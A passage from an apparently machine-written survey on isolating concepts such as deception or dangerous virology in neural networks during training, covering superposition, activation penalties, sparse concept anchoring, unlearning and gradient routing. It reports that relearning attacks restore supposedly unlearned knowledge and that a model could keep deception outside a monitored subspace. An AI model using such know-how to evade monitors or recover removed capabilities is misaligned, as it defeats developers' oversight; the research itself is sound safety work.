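# Isolating safety-relevant features in neural networks during training

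## What does it mean to isolate a feature, and why does ordinary training not do it?

A neural network is a long calculation whose constants are called parameters, or weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts these parameters in small steps until the network's outputs on a large body of examples have a low error, or loss. Developers choose the examples and the measure of error, but not how the network arrives at its outputs, and training doesn't show them where a given fact or skill has ended up among billions of parameters. This matters when, for example, a developer might want a language model that has no working knowledge of dangerous pathogens, or an alarm that goes off when a model deceives its user. Both would be easier to build if the relevant parts of the network were in a known place.

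Most attempts to find where a network represents a feature start from a finished model. The alternative is to choose the location in advance and train the network to put the feature there. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) argue in *Gradient Routing* that this could save developers from having to understand a whole network, because controlling the few mechanisms that matter for safety might be enough. In their method, gradient routing, the label on a training example determines which parts of the network that example can update. Other researchers add penalties on the network's internal values or train modules that they can later remove.

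In this literature, a feature is a property of the input or of the model's own processing that the model represents internally, such as "this text is about viruses". A feature is isolated when only a chosen part of the model represents it and that part represents little else.

### Features as directions

Today's language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from a vector and adds the result back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own but lets later layers use what earlier layers added. A network's activations are the numbers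 it computes at its intermediate layers, including the residual stream. They change with every input, while the parameters stay fixed once training ends.

There is no reason to expect each coordinate of the residual stream to stand for one thing. Rotating the whole stream, and every matrix that touches it to match, would change the coordinates entirely but leave the model's behavior exactly the same. Researchers therefore look for directions rather than single coordinates. The usual working hypothesis is that each feature has its own direction, and that an activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by the feature's strength.

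The hypothesis has held up reasonably well in large models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) studied a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model, using sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that learn to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Their largest dictionary had about 34 million entries, roughly 65% of which never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. The rest included directions for the Golden Gate Bridge, errors in code, deception, sycophancy and power-seeking, and manipulating these directions changed the model's output accordingly. The researchers warned against reading too much into the list, because a direction that responds to the topic of lying may have little to do with whether the model itself is lying.

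Three tools work on directions. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a feature from activations. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations to change behavior, and ablation removes the direction from them. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical method for steering and ablation. It averages the activations on prompts that call for a refusal, averages those on harmless prompts, and subtracts one average from the other. Scaling the difference to length 1 gives a refusal direction r. Steering replaces an activation x with x + αr, where α sets the strength, and ablation replaces it with x − (x·r)r.

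Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, repeat the old criticism that a probe can read a property from a model's activations even when the model doesn't use that property. Only an intervention, such as steering or ablation, can show that the model uses it.

### Superposition

Features are hard to isolate mainly because a network has too few dimensions to give each one a direction at right angles to all the others. A space of m dimensions holds at most m such directions. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) points out that Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, has a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions and a vocabulary of more than 128,000 tokens. Such a model also has to distinguish things more complex than tokens. The network therefore uses superposition, which means it represents more features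 than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap.

This works because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with its dimension, and because most features are absent from most inputs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a small example with three features in a plane. Their directions are 120° apart, so each pair has a dot product of −½. If only one feature is present, at strength t, the readings along the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2. A rectifier, a common network component that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the two false readings, so the plane can represent any one of the three features without error. But if all three are present at equal strength, their vectors cancel and the result is identical to an empty input, so superposition depends on features seldom occurring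 together.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training produces such arrangements on its own. They trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, in a pentagon. Some overlap is unavoidable when directions outnumber dimensions. For d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the squared overlaps summed over all ordered pairs come to at least d(d − m)/m, which is 7.5 for the pentagon.

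Ordinary training favors this interference over dropping features because dropping them raises the loss more. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) varied the degree of superposition in a toy model and found that, at equal width, more superposition went with lower loss. They then examined the vectors for output tokens in four families of open language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. All four families showed strong superposition, with squared overlaps between vectors that shrank roughly as one over the width. The paper proposes encouraging superposition to improve the performance of small models. The measurements on real models don't cover abstract concepts such as deception, but it is clear enough that training rewards superposition, which works against isolating features.

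Overlap is concentrated among related features. If it were of the order of one over the width everywhere, a developer could ignore most of it, because at a width of 4,096 the typical cosine between two directions would be under 0.02. According to *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), networks with little room to spare arrange correlated features by how often they occur together, so that the interference between them helps the reconstruction and semantic clusters form. Dangerous virology and ordinary biology often occur together, so the pairs that a developer would most like to separate are likely to be among those that training pushes together.

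It is less certain how much of the overlap a model needs. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, fine-tuned sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with various penalties on overlap between dictionary directions, and then adapted the model around each autoencoder. The penalties reduced overlap without lowering accuracy on school mathematics problems. This was one narrow task and a short fine-tuning run, but it suggests that some entanglement, the sharing of representations between things one would like to separate, occurs only because nothing in training discourages it.

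*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same image of a skull, one produced by open-ended evolutionary search and the other by conventional training. The evolved network keeps different concepts mostly separate, while the conventionally trained one splits single concepts into redundant pieces and mixes these with unrelated ones. Networks that each draw a single image are weak evidence about language models, but they show that a loss computed only from outputs does not determine how a network organizes concepts internally.

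### What an overlap costs

Let u be the direction of an unwanted feature, with length 1. Ablation replaces every activation x by

x' = x − (x·u)u.

The dot product x·u measures how far x extends along u, and after the subtraction x'·u = 0. Now take a wanted feature whose direction v also has length 1, and write c = v·u for the cosine of the angle between the two. Ablation turns v into v − cu, and the squared length of what remains is

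|v − cu|² = 1 − 2c² + c² = 1 − c².

With c = 0.5, an angle of 60°, the wanted feature loses 25% of its squared length. With c = 0.1 it loses 1%.

Steering is more sensitive to overlap than ablation is. Adding αu to the activations shifts the reading along v by αc, so at c = 0.1 a tenth of the push lands on the wrong feature, whereas ablation would have reduced that feature by one percent. Small overlaps also add up over many features. For a simplified linear model, Miller and colleagues prove an upper bound on the gap between the intended and actual effects of an intervention. The part of the bound that depends on the intervention grows with the sum of the target's squared overlaps with all other features. Deleting more dimensions also removes more of other features. When a block of k dimensions out of m is deleted, a direction with no special relation to the block loses on average k/m of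 its squared length, which is about 1% for 41 dimensions out of 4,096 but 25% for 1,024.

### Three things called isolation

The formula above concerns a subspace, which is a set of directions in activation space. Isolating a feature can mean confining it to a subspace, but it can also mean confining it to a set of parameters, such as a block of neurons that a developer can delete. Isolation can also mean low overlap between the representations of two domains, such as virology and the rest of biology, wherever those representations are in the model. A method can achieve one of these without the others.

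Even if training confines a concept to one coordinate of the residual stream, the weights that compute the concept before it reaches that coordinate may be scattered over many layers and serve other purposes too. Zeroing the coordinate leaves those weights in place. Removing a property from the activations at one layer also doesn't reliably remove it from later layers. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) recounts experiments in which researchers did this and could often still train a probe to read the property at a later layer.

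Suppose instead that training has confined the concept to a reserved block of neurons. The developer then knows which neurons to delete. But those neurons add their output to the same residual stream as all the others, and unless something prevents it, they will use directions that other features also use. A probe or steering vector would then have no direction that represents only that concept.

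Low overlap between features does not guarantee either of these. In a simple example from Shi and colleagues, two features lie along perpendicular directions, each aligned with one neuron. Rotating both directions by 45° keeps them perpendicular, so their overlap is still zero, but each neuron now responds to both features, and deleting either neuron damages both.

### Completeness and exclusivity

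Two conditions determine how well a concept has been isolated, whether the reserved part is a subspace or a block of weights. Completeness means that everything about the concept lies in the reserved part, and exclusivity means that little else does. Either condition is trivial to meet alone. Reserving the entire model guarantees completeness, and reserving a coordinate the model never uses guarantees exclusivity but isolates nothing.

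Earlier work uses similar pairs of conditions under other names. *DCI-ES* (2022) builds on a framework that scores "completeness" by how many variables it takes to capture one underlying factor, and "disentanglement" by how many factors one variable captures. Canby and colleagues apply a similar pair to interventions, where "completeness" measures how thoroughly an edit transforms the targeted property and "selectivity" measures how little it disturbs other properties. They tested several editing methods on BERT, an early language model, with the grammatical number of nouns as the targeted property. Every method traded completeness against selectivity, and none satisfied both.

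An early attempt to isolate gender information in word vectors during training was incomplete. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) had identified a single direction that captured gender bias and removed it from finished vectors. In 2018, Zhao and colleagues instead changed the training loss to gather gender information in the last coordinate of each vector, which a user could then drop. Gonen and Goldberg tested both methods in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019). They trained a classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most gender-biased words and had it predict the gender association of the other 4,000. It was right 96.53% of the time on the vectors from the modified training, compared with 98.65% on ordinary vectors. Stereotyped words also still clustered together. For example, "nurse" was no longer close to explicitly feminine words, but it was close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".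 Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the gender direction was a good way to measure the bias but did not determine it.

The three uses of isolation, deletion, steering and monitoring, depend differently on completeness and exclusivity. Deletion needs completeness to remove the whole concept and exclusivity to leave the rest of the model intact. Steering toward a behavior depends chiefly on exclusivity, because the direction has to drive the behavior and disturb little else, while traces of the concept elsewhere do no great harm. Steering away from a behavior is closer to deletion, since any copy outside the reserved part can keep the behavior going. For an auditor who monitors the reserved part, exclusivity reduces false alarms. Completeness determines how much the auditor can conclude when the reserved part is inactive, because the model could be using a copy of the concept stored elsewhere.

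Completeness is the harder of the two to verify because it requires showing that the feature is absent outside the reserved part. A linear probe that finds nothing there is weak evidence, since a nonlinear readout might still recover the feature. Shi and colleagues consider two rare, independent features stored as opposite directions in a single dimension. The best linear readout explains at most half the variance of either, but a rectifier recovers both almost perfectly as they become rarer.

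### Removal, and how to test it

Experiments on deletion divide the data into a forget set, whose effect the developer wants to remove, and a retain set, on which the model must still perform well. One experiment by Cloud and colleagues uses simple children's stories. The forget set is every story that mentions a forest, tree or woodland, about a fifth of the total.

The most direct remedy is data filtering, which means leaving the forget set out and training from scratch. Cloud and colleagues call it a gold standard, and *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) defines successful unlearning partly as behaving like a model retrained without the data in question. However, filtering depends on good labels, and a model can still gain an ability when the relevant data are left out. Cloud and colleagues trained an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it) on only half of the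 ten handwritten digits, and the other half could still be rebuilt from its encodings with little error.

Post-hoc unlearning, by contrast, is further training of a finished model. A standard method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), fine-tunes the model to corrupt its internal representations of the forget set. Afterwards the loss on the forget set is high, but this doesn't show that the information is gone, because loss measures only outputs. A small change late in the calculation can block an output while leaving everything before it intact. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) edited a model's weights so that it no longer produced a secret. One to three steps of training on the secret brought it back, depending on which weights had been edited. For the paper's main edit, one step was enough, and a probe could already read the secret perfectly from the edited model before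 that step.

The relearning test measures this weakness by fine-tuning the model on a little of the removed material and tracking how fast the capability returns. Conventional unlearning does badly on tests of whether hidden knowledge can be recovered. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) covers RMU and two other kinds of method. For all of them, an attack recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy on knowledge from pretraining, provided the unlearning had left the model's other abilities largely intact.

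The test needs a control, because fine-tuning on the removed material also teaches it. A filtered model can be given the same fine-tuning, and the result suggests that knowledge survived only if the tested model recovers it faster than the filtered one. Another safeguard is to fine-tune on material that cannot contain the answers. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a few samples from the forget set, or closely related to it, fully restored what a model had supposedly forgotten, while unrelated samples did not. Biology material also restored knowledge of cybersecurity, which it is unlikely to have taught.

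Slow relearning can also be misleading. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) applies a relearning attack to 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The RMU version regained 27 percentage points of accuracy, and a variant of RMU regained 30. Some versions seemed to resist the attack only because unlearning had damaged them so broadly that they could not easily relearn anything. A relearning score therefore needs to be read alongside the model's performance on the retain set.

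## Can a penalty on activations put a concept in a chosen subspace?

A penalty on activations is an extra term in the loss that depends on a network's internal values rather than its outputs. Zhao and colleagues' modified word-vector training was an early, incomplete attempt at something similar. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (Fraser and Wielopolski, 2025) introduced a more elaborate method, in which the developer chooses a direction before training and a small number of labeled examples then draw the concept toward it. The published tests all use colors, which make it easy to check what ended up in the chosen direction.

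### The penalties one by one

The first tests used an autoencoder. Its encoder turns a color, given as amounts of red, green and blue, into a vector of four or five numbers. The network divides this vector by its length to get z, and the decoder rebuilds the color from z. Since z has length 1, it lies on a sphere, and the dot product of two such vectors is the cosine of the angle between them.

The loss adds two kinds of penalty to the reconstruction error:

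loss = reconstruction error + λ₀ · separation + Σ λ_c · (penalties for concept c)

The weights λ change during training. The separation penalty averages (zᵢ·zⱼ)¹⁰⁰ over every pair of examples in a batch. A pair with a cosine of 0.99 contributes 0.37, while a pair with a cosine of 0.9 contributes less than 0.00003. The penalty therefore spreads out examples that nearly coincide and hardly affects the rest.

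For an example that carries the concept's label, the anchor penalty is

1 − z·v,

where v is the chosen direction. It is 0 when the example lies exactly on v, 1 when it is at right angles to v, and 2 when it points the opposite way. Some concepts don't fit on one direction. Hue, for instance, runs in a circle. For these there is a subspace penalty, which adds up zᵢ² over all coordinates i *outside* a reserved set D. It pulls labeled examples into D and lets training decide how to arrange them there.

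Neither penalty keeps other concepts out of the reserved place. In the terms of the previous section, they do nothing for exclusivity. Fraser and Wielopolski therefore add repulsive versions of both:

- The anti-anchor penalty, max(0, z·v), applies to anything within 90° of a direction.
- The anti-subspace penalty adds up zᵢ² over the coordinates *inside* D.

The repulsive penalties apply to all examples, so they need no labels. But "all examples" includes the ones that belong in the reserved place, and there the two kinds of penalty conflict. Suppose the reserved set is the first coordinate, z₁, and that the anchor and anti-subspace penalties have weights a and r. Ignoring the other terms, a labeled example pays

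a(1 − z₁) + r·z₁²,

which is lowest at z₁ = a/(2r), or at z₁ = 1 if that ratio is above 1. With equal weights, a red example would come to rest at 0.5, only halfway along its own axis. Scarce labels make this worse. In the color experiments pure red received its label only 8% of the time, so its average anchor weight was 0.08a, and it would reach the end of the axis only if a were at least 25 times r.

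Changing the penalty weights during training avoids the conflict. Repulsion is strong early on, while the arrangement of colors is still easy to change, and empties the coordinate. It then fades so that red can occupy it. In runs of 1,500 steps, the anchor penalty became dominant at around step 200, and the anti-subspace penalty had fallen almost to zero by step 750. Fraser and Wielopolski found no fixed weights that worked well in any of their experiments.

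### Deleting red, and what happened to cyan

The training data were 96,064 random draws from a grid of 512 colors. Each draw received the label "red" with probability 0.08·[r(1 − g/2 − b/2)]⁸, where r, g and b are the amounts of red, green and blue on a scale from 0 to 1. This probability is 8% for pure red and 0.8% for an orange with g = 0.5. On average, 83 draws per run received the label, or about 0.09% of draws. Each color came up nearly 190 times, so pure red received the label about 15 times per run, and most of the other labels went to colors close to pure red.

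For each experiment, Fraser and Wielopolski trained 60 networks that differed only in their random starting point. One design used attraction alone and had four latent dimensions. Red was anchored at (1, 0, 0, 0), and about 108 more labels drew vivid colors of all hues into the first two coordinates. The other design had five dimensions and added repulsion from the first coordinate and from the direction opposite to red.

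They then removed red in two ways. Suppression subtracts the red component from z while the network runs, leaving the weights unchanged. Weight ablation permanently zeroes the encoder weights that write to the first coordinate and the decoder weights that read from it. The table gives the resulting increase in mean squared error. Before the intervention, the error was 0.00 for every color.

| Color | Attraction only, suppression | Attraction only, weight ablation | With repulsion, suppression | With repulsion, weight ablation |
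|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | +0.28 | +0.33 | +0.21 | +0.34 |
| Cyan | +0.00 | +0.34 | +0.00 | +0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, gray, white | +0.00 | +0.00 | +0.00 | +0.00 |

Rebuilding pure red as a middle gray gives an error of 0.25, and rebuilding it as a random color gives about 0.33 on average. An increase of 0.34 therefore means the color is gone. These two values are expected values, although Fraser and Wielopolski call them theoretical bounds, and some measured errors are slightly above them.

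With attraction alone, the anchor penalty pulled red to one end of an axis but did not keep other colors away from the other end. The network placed cyan, red's complement, at that other end, so deleting the red coordinate destroyed cyan as thoroughly as red. Pairs of features in the toy models of superposition shared a dimension in the same way, by pointing in opposite directions.

Suppression left cyan unchanged only because it was one-sided. In the full version of the formula, the strength of suppression depends on max(0, z·v), which is zero for any color that points away from red. The ordinary ablation formula, x − (x·u)u, has no such condition and would have removed cyan's component along the red direction.

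The comparison between the two designs is not perfectly controlled, because the design with repulsion also had an extra latent dimension, an extra hidden layer, and no penalty on vivid colors. In a further experiment with four dimensions and only the red anchor, weight ablation still damaged cyan (+0.25), so the vivid-color penalty did not cause the damage. But no published experiment uses the larger network without repulsion, so it is unclear how much the extra dimension and layer helped.

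The table also shows the best networks rather than typical ones. Fraser and Wielopolski scored each network by how well a color's similarity to red predicted the damage to that color, measured as R². They excluded every network that another one beat overall on selectivity, reconstruction and conformity to the planned layout, then chose the most selective of the rest. This selection made little difference for suppression, where the chosen network scored 0.99 and the average over 60 runs was 0.95 ± 0.02. The difference was larger for weight ablation, where the chosen network scored 0.98 and the average was 0.86 ± 0.15. A developer who trained a single network with repulsion could get a noticeably less selective deletion than the table suggests.

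Part of the variation comes from normalization. After weight ablation, the network rescales whatever remains of the vector to length 1. For pure red almost nothing remains, so the direction of the rescaled vector is close to arbitrary. According to *concept control in transformers with sparse concept anchoring*, a Manifund funding page where Fraser posts progress reports, a later change eliminated the variation between runs by giving the network a fixed target to which it redirects deleted inputs.

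Fraser and Wielopolski also point out that someone who inspects the encoder could notice that certain inputs have unusually small vectors after the deletion and infer what was deleted. They did not test whether this would help anyone restore the concept, and they ran no relearning test.

The last autoencoder experiment deleted vivid colors, a concept that needs two dimensions. The subspace penalty moved these colors into the first two coordinates, with no separate anchor for red. Ablating the weights for both coordinates raised the error for red by 0.33, cyan by 0.31, purple by 0.19 and lime by 0.16, and left black, gray and white intact. A curved concept can therefore still be removed if the developer has reserved enough dimensions for it.

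### The same method in a small transformer

In 2026 Fraser moved on to a transformer that completes equations such as "red + blue = purple". Its vocabulary has 216 colors, and its residual stream has 64 dimensions, with every vector again scaled to length 1. An ordinary model trained on these equations learns the geometry of color, and a linear probe can read the amounts of red, green and blue from the vector for each color word. The color vectors in that model are nearly perpendicular to every coordinate axis, so they start with almost no component along an axis reserved for red.

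Labels were coarser than in the autoencoder because each applied to a whole equation, without marking which word was the red one. About 0.12% of training lines were labeled. Pure red accounted for 31% of these, and the ten reddest colors for 85%.

The anchored models were about as accurate as the ordinary one, with the share of equations completed exactly right differing by at most 0.02. Red moved to the chosen axis, but with the anchor penalty alone, the other colors also moved toward the red direction. In equations that contained red, the vectors at the plus sign, the equals sign and the other color moved toward it too, because the penalty averaged over all positions and pulled on each equally.

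Fraser's reports on Manifund describe six preregistered experiments, several of which contradicted some of their own hypotheses. Adding the anti-subspace penalty separated the colors again. Restricting the anchor penalty to the first color in the equation worked even better, but in ordinary text nobody can say in advance which word holds the concept. Fraser therefore replaced the average over positions with a soft minimum,

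−(1/ω) · ln[(1/n) Σ exp(−ω·dᵢ)],

where dᵢ = 1 − zᵢ·v is the anchor penalty at position i, n is the number of positions and ω sets how sharply the minimum concentrates. The pull on each position is proportional to exp(−ω·dᵢ), so it falls mostly on the position already closest to the anchor. For example, suppose that one of five positions has a penalty of 0.2 and the other four have a penalty of 1. With ω = 5, the closest position receives 93% of the pull, compared with 20% under a plain average. In a later experiment either color in the equation could trigger the label, and the pull still found the red one.

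The last of the six experiments tested which parts of the training method were necessary. Fraser could drop the anchor's schedule and half of the training, but not the schedule for repulsion. When repulsion was constant, with the same total strength, the model lost the gradation that places orange, for example, partly along the red axis.

By September 2026 Fraser had not tried to suppress or delete red in the transformer, which is the most important test. The measurements so far show where one representation of red is. But to answer "red + blue =", the model has to move information about red from the first word to the position where it predicts the answer, and it could use other directions to do so. If red is confined to its axis, deleting that axis should make the model fail on equations that involve red without affecting its answers to the others.

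Larger language models add a complication: a concept's direction changes between layers. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) tracked 17 concepts through 29 models. Each concept's direction rotated across the layers where the model assembled it, and settled only once assembly was complete. In 15.4% of the 493 combinations of model and concept, the directions at the start and end of these layers were almost perpendicular. Fraser's method pins red to the same axis throughout the residual stream, which may be a much stronger constraint in a large model than in one that mixes colors. A developer could pin the concept only after its direction has settled, but that would leave the earlier layers unconstrained.

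### Penalties on thousands of named concepts

Other researchers have used penalties to separate named concepts in full-size language models. The largest such test used Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained it from scratch on 1.35 trillion tokens. It is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one.

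A concept module just before the output layer replaces the model's final activation vector h with a sum of three parts, k + u + ε. The first part, k, is a sum over more than 33,000 named concepts, each with its own learned direction and an activation between 0 and 1. The second, u, is the same kind of sum over a larger number of unnamed concepts, and ε is the remainder of h. The output layer is linear, so a developer can calculate exactly how much each concept added to the score of each possible token.

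The labels came from an automated pipeline that marked which concepts occur in each chunk of text. As in Fraser's equations, a label doesn't say which token it refers to. Madsen and colleagues deal with this by calculating the probability that the concept appears at least once in the chunk,

1 − Π(1 − kₜ),

where kₜ is the concept's activation at token t, and the product runs over the chunk's hidden tokens. Ten tokens at 0.2 each give 0.89. A concept loss then compares this probability with the label.

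Another penalty separates the named part, k, from the unnamed part, u. It is proportional to the sum of the squared covariances between the coordinates of k and those of u, and it is zero when neither part helps to predict the other linearly. The penalty updates only the component that produces u, so it pushes the unnamed concepts away from the named ones without moving the named ones.

The concept activations can still encode information beyond their own concepts, a problem called concept leakage. For example, the model may lower its language-modeling loss by using the "sports" activation to encode gender as well. To limit leakage, Madsen and colleagues replace the model's own activations in the sum with the true labels, always at the start of training and less often later.

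This did not reduce performance much. In smaller models trained across three orders of magnitude of compute, the performance loss from the module stayed small and did not grow with scale. The measured separation between named and unnamed concepts improved. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute.

The named concepts are not necessarily isolated from one another, because no penalty separates them. Madsen and colleagues argue that the module avoids superposition because each concept has its own direction, but concepts with their own directions can still overlap. For 33,000 directions at a width of 4,096, the width of Llama 3 8B, the bound from the previous section implies that the squared overlaps between one direction and all the others add up to at least 7 on average.

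The problem with cyan also recurs at this scale. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted the concept "academic and commercial publishing" from the output scores, unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely because they happened to point in the opposite direction. Their remedy, which resembles one-sided suppression, is to subtract the concept's contribution only from tokens that it would have made more likely. This protects the unrelated tokens but leaves them on the same axis as the concept.

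The module also sits at the end of the network. A forum post about the model, *Steerling-8B*, objects that a loss that ties activations to labels could make a model look interpretable even if the labeled concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. Changing a concept's activation in the module changes the output scores by a known amount, which answers part of this objection, but it doesn't show that the earlier layers used that concept to reach their result. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim that humans can understand the whole model.

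Smaller projects give reasons for caution about penalties of this kind. *The Illusion of Control* (2026) describes a text generator with a separate block of numbers for each attribute and a penalty that pushes the blocks toward right angles. An earlier version also had a loss meant to keep replacing one block from changing the classifier predictions for the others. Since each classifier read only its own block, that loss was always zero and taught the model nothing. A perfect separation score can therefore result from how the developer designed the test. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) applies a similar idea to weights, with a penalty that keeps the changes from safety fine-tuning perpendicular to the existing weights. It concludes that the field still needs methods with more consistent benefits.

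### From "red" to "deception"

Jesse Hoogland, who heads the research organization Timaeus and recommended Fraser's project to a funder, commented on Manifund that he was wary of starting with concepts as abstract as deception. Fraser agreed and plans to study sentiment, formality and refusal in small language models first. Deception would be harder for at least three reasons.

Labeling could make it hard to isolate deception in a language model with an activation penalty. Fraser and Wielopolski made their labels noisy on purpose, but the noise was benign. It came from a formula based on each color's exact redness, and most mistaken labels fell on colors that were nearly red. For text, they suggest labeling passages by source or with automated tools, and applying a weak penalty to every token of a labeled passage. Such labels would probably be wrong in systematic ways. They might cover every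 lie in a crime novel, for example, and the anchor penalty would then put the topic of lying in the chosen subspace instead of the model's own deception. The method could also require too many labels. Fraser and Wielopolski expect that more complicated concepts may need a larger share of labeled examples, and even 0.1% of a trillion-token corpus is a billion tokens.

Deception may also not be a single direction. Concealing a fact, flattering a user and faking a test result may have little in common inside a model. In *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, a post about the autoencoder work, Fraser proposes reserving more dimensions than the concept is likely to need and letting the model use as many of them as necessary during training. The hue experiment offers some support for this, but the number of dimensions was known in advance. Fraser calls the approach speculative for concepts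 whose shape is unknown. Reserving too many dimensions also wastes space, since repulsion keeps everything else out of dimensions the model could have used.

The hardest problem is that the model can keep a second copy of the concept. In the autoencoder, the sphere prevents this for pure red, at least at the layer with the penalty. If z has length 1 and lies exactly on v, all its other coordinates are zero. This works because a pure red input contains nothing except red. The activation vector for a deceptive sentence about a used car also has to represent the car, the price and the grammar, so it can lie only partly along the reserved direction. At a cosine of 0.5, 75% of its squared length is elsewhere, and the anchor penalty doesn't restrict what that part represents. Fraser and Wielopolski have a related worry that a transformer could bypass the anchored representation through its residual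 connections.

Fraser argues in the same post that the method gives a model no reason to hide a concept, because the penalties only affect where the model represents the concept, not whether it does. This is true of the anchor penalty, but the repulsive penalties apply to every example, including unlabeled deceptive ones. That did no harm with colors, because pure red usually went unlabeled but was labeled on some draws. But if labelers consistently miss one kind of deception, the only penalties that act on it push it out of the reserved coordinates. The model could then learn it elsewhere early in training, while repulsion is strongest, and have little reason to move it later.

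## Can gradients be routed so that knowledge is learned in a chosen place?

Every activation penalty adds a training goal, and these goals can conflict, as attraction and repulsion did for the color red. Gradient routing instead leaves the forward pass and the loss unchanged and controls only which parameters learn from which examples. Cloud and colleagues, who posted the method in October 2024, tested it on images, on language models of up to 0.7 billion parameters, and on an agent in a small gridworld, which a later section covers.

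### The masked backward pass

In the forward pass of a training step, the network processes an example, and its output determines the loss. In the backward pass, an algorithm called backpropagation works back through the layers from the loss and calculates each parameter's gradient, which is how much the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. The optimizer then moves each parameter a small step in the direction opposite to its gradient.

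Gradient routing multiplies some of these gradients by a mask that depends on the example. In its most general form, the developer can set a separate mask weight for every connection in the calculation. In practice, it takes one line of code after each chosen layer:

```
h = mask * h + (1 - mask) * h.detach()
```

Here h is the layer's activations, and `detach()` returns the same numbers but makes backpropagation treat them as constants. Since mask and 1 − mask sum to 1, the right-hand side equals h, so the output and the loss stay the same. But the derivative of the right-hand side with respect to h is mask. A mask of 1 lets the gradient through, 0 stops it, and a fraction weakens it. A negative mask reverses it, so updates to the parameters that produce h push the loss on that example up.

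In a small example, a layer has two neurons, one reserved for the topic of forests and one ordinary. Each neuron multiplies an input of 1 by an incoming weight of 0.5 to get its activation. The network multiplies each activation by an outgoing weight of 0.5 and adds the results, giving an output of 0.5. If the right answer is 1 and the loss is half the squared error, all four weights have a gradient of −0.25. At a learning rate of 0.4, an unlabeled example raises all four from 0.5 to 0.6.

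Suppose the same example carries the label "forest", which sets the mask to 1 for the reserved neuron and 0 for the ordinary one. The output is still 0.5 and the loss 0.125. The reserved neuron's incoming weight rises to 0.6 as before, but the ordinary neuron's stays at 0.5. Both outgoing weights still rise to 0.6, because the mask sits before them. The forest example therefore still changes the ordinary neuron's connection to the output, which a later version of the method prevents.

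Cloud and colleagues see the unchanged loss as an advantage. If a developer uses imperfect labels to reward or punish outputs, the model can learn to exploit the errors in the labels. With gradient routing, the labels influence where learning happens, and getting around them does not lower the model's loss. However, the updates no longer follow the direction that lowers the loss fastest, so a routed network can end up with a higher loss than an ordinary one.

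### Splitting an encoding of digits

The first experiment used an autoencoder that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. Images of the digits 0 to 4 could train the encoder only through the first 16 numbers, and images of 5 to 9 only through the last 16. The decoder received all 32.

Cloud and colleagues trained two more decoders, which they call certificates, to find out what each half of the encoding contained. Each one learns to rebuild every digit from one half. Its gradients stop before the encoder, so training it can't alter the encoding. The certificates are three-layer nonlinear networks, so they are a stricter test than linear probes, although a stronger decoder might still find information that they miss.

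The table gives the error of the certificate for the second half, averaged over 20 runs. If the split is clean, this certificate should rebuild digits 5 to 9 well and digits 0 to 4 badly.

| Training | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no penalties | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Ordinary, with penalties | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Gradient routing, with penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Gradient routing of 5–9 only, with a stronger penalty | 0.23 | 0.13 |
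| No routing, trained on 5–9 only, with a penalty | 0.27 | 0.11 |

Routing produced a clear split only when training used penalties. The main one was an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute values in the encoding and pushes numbers the network doesn't need toward zero. Another penalty discouraged correlation between the halves, but the split still appeared without it. With neither penalty, routing failed. The certificate rebuilt both groups of digits badly, or both well if each group had its own decoder.

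The last row of the table weakens the case for routing here, because an L1 penalty and filtered data produced most of the split without it. The fourth row is better evidence for routing. Images of 0 to 4 could train the whole encoding, including the half not meant for them, and the certificate still showed less information about them in that half.

Handwritten digits are a hard case because they share strokes and curves, so a network can benefit from representing them together. A similar experiment with photographs in 100 classes separated the first 50 classes from the other 50, but accuracy fell considerably. Brief tests indicated that the routing, not the penalty, caused the drop.

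### One coordinate for California

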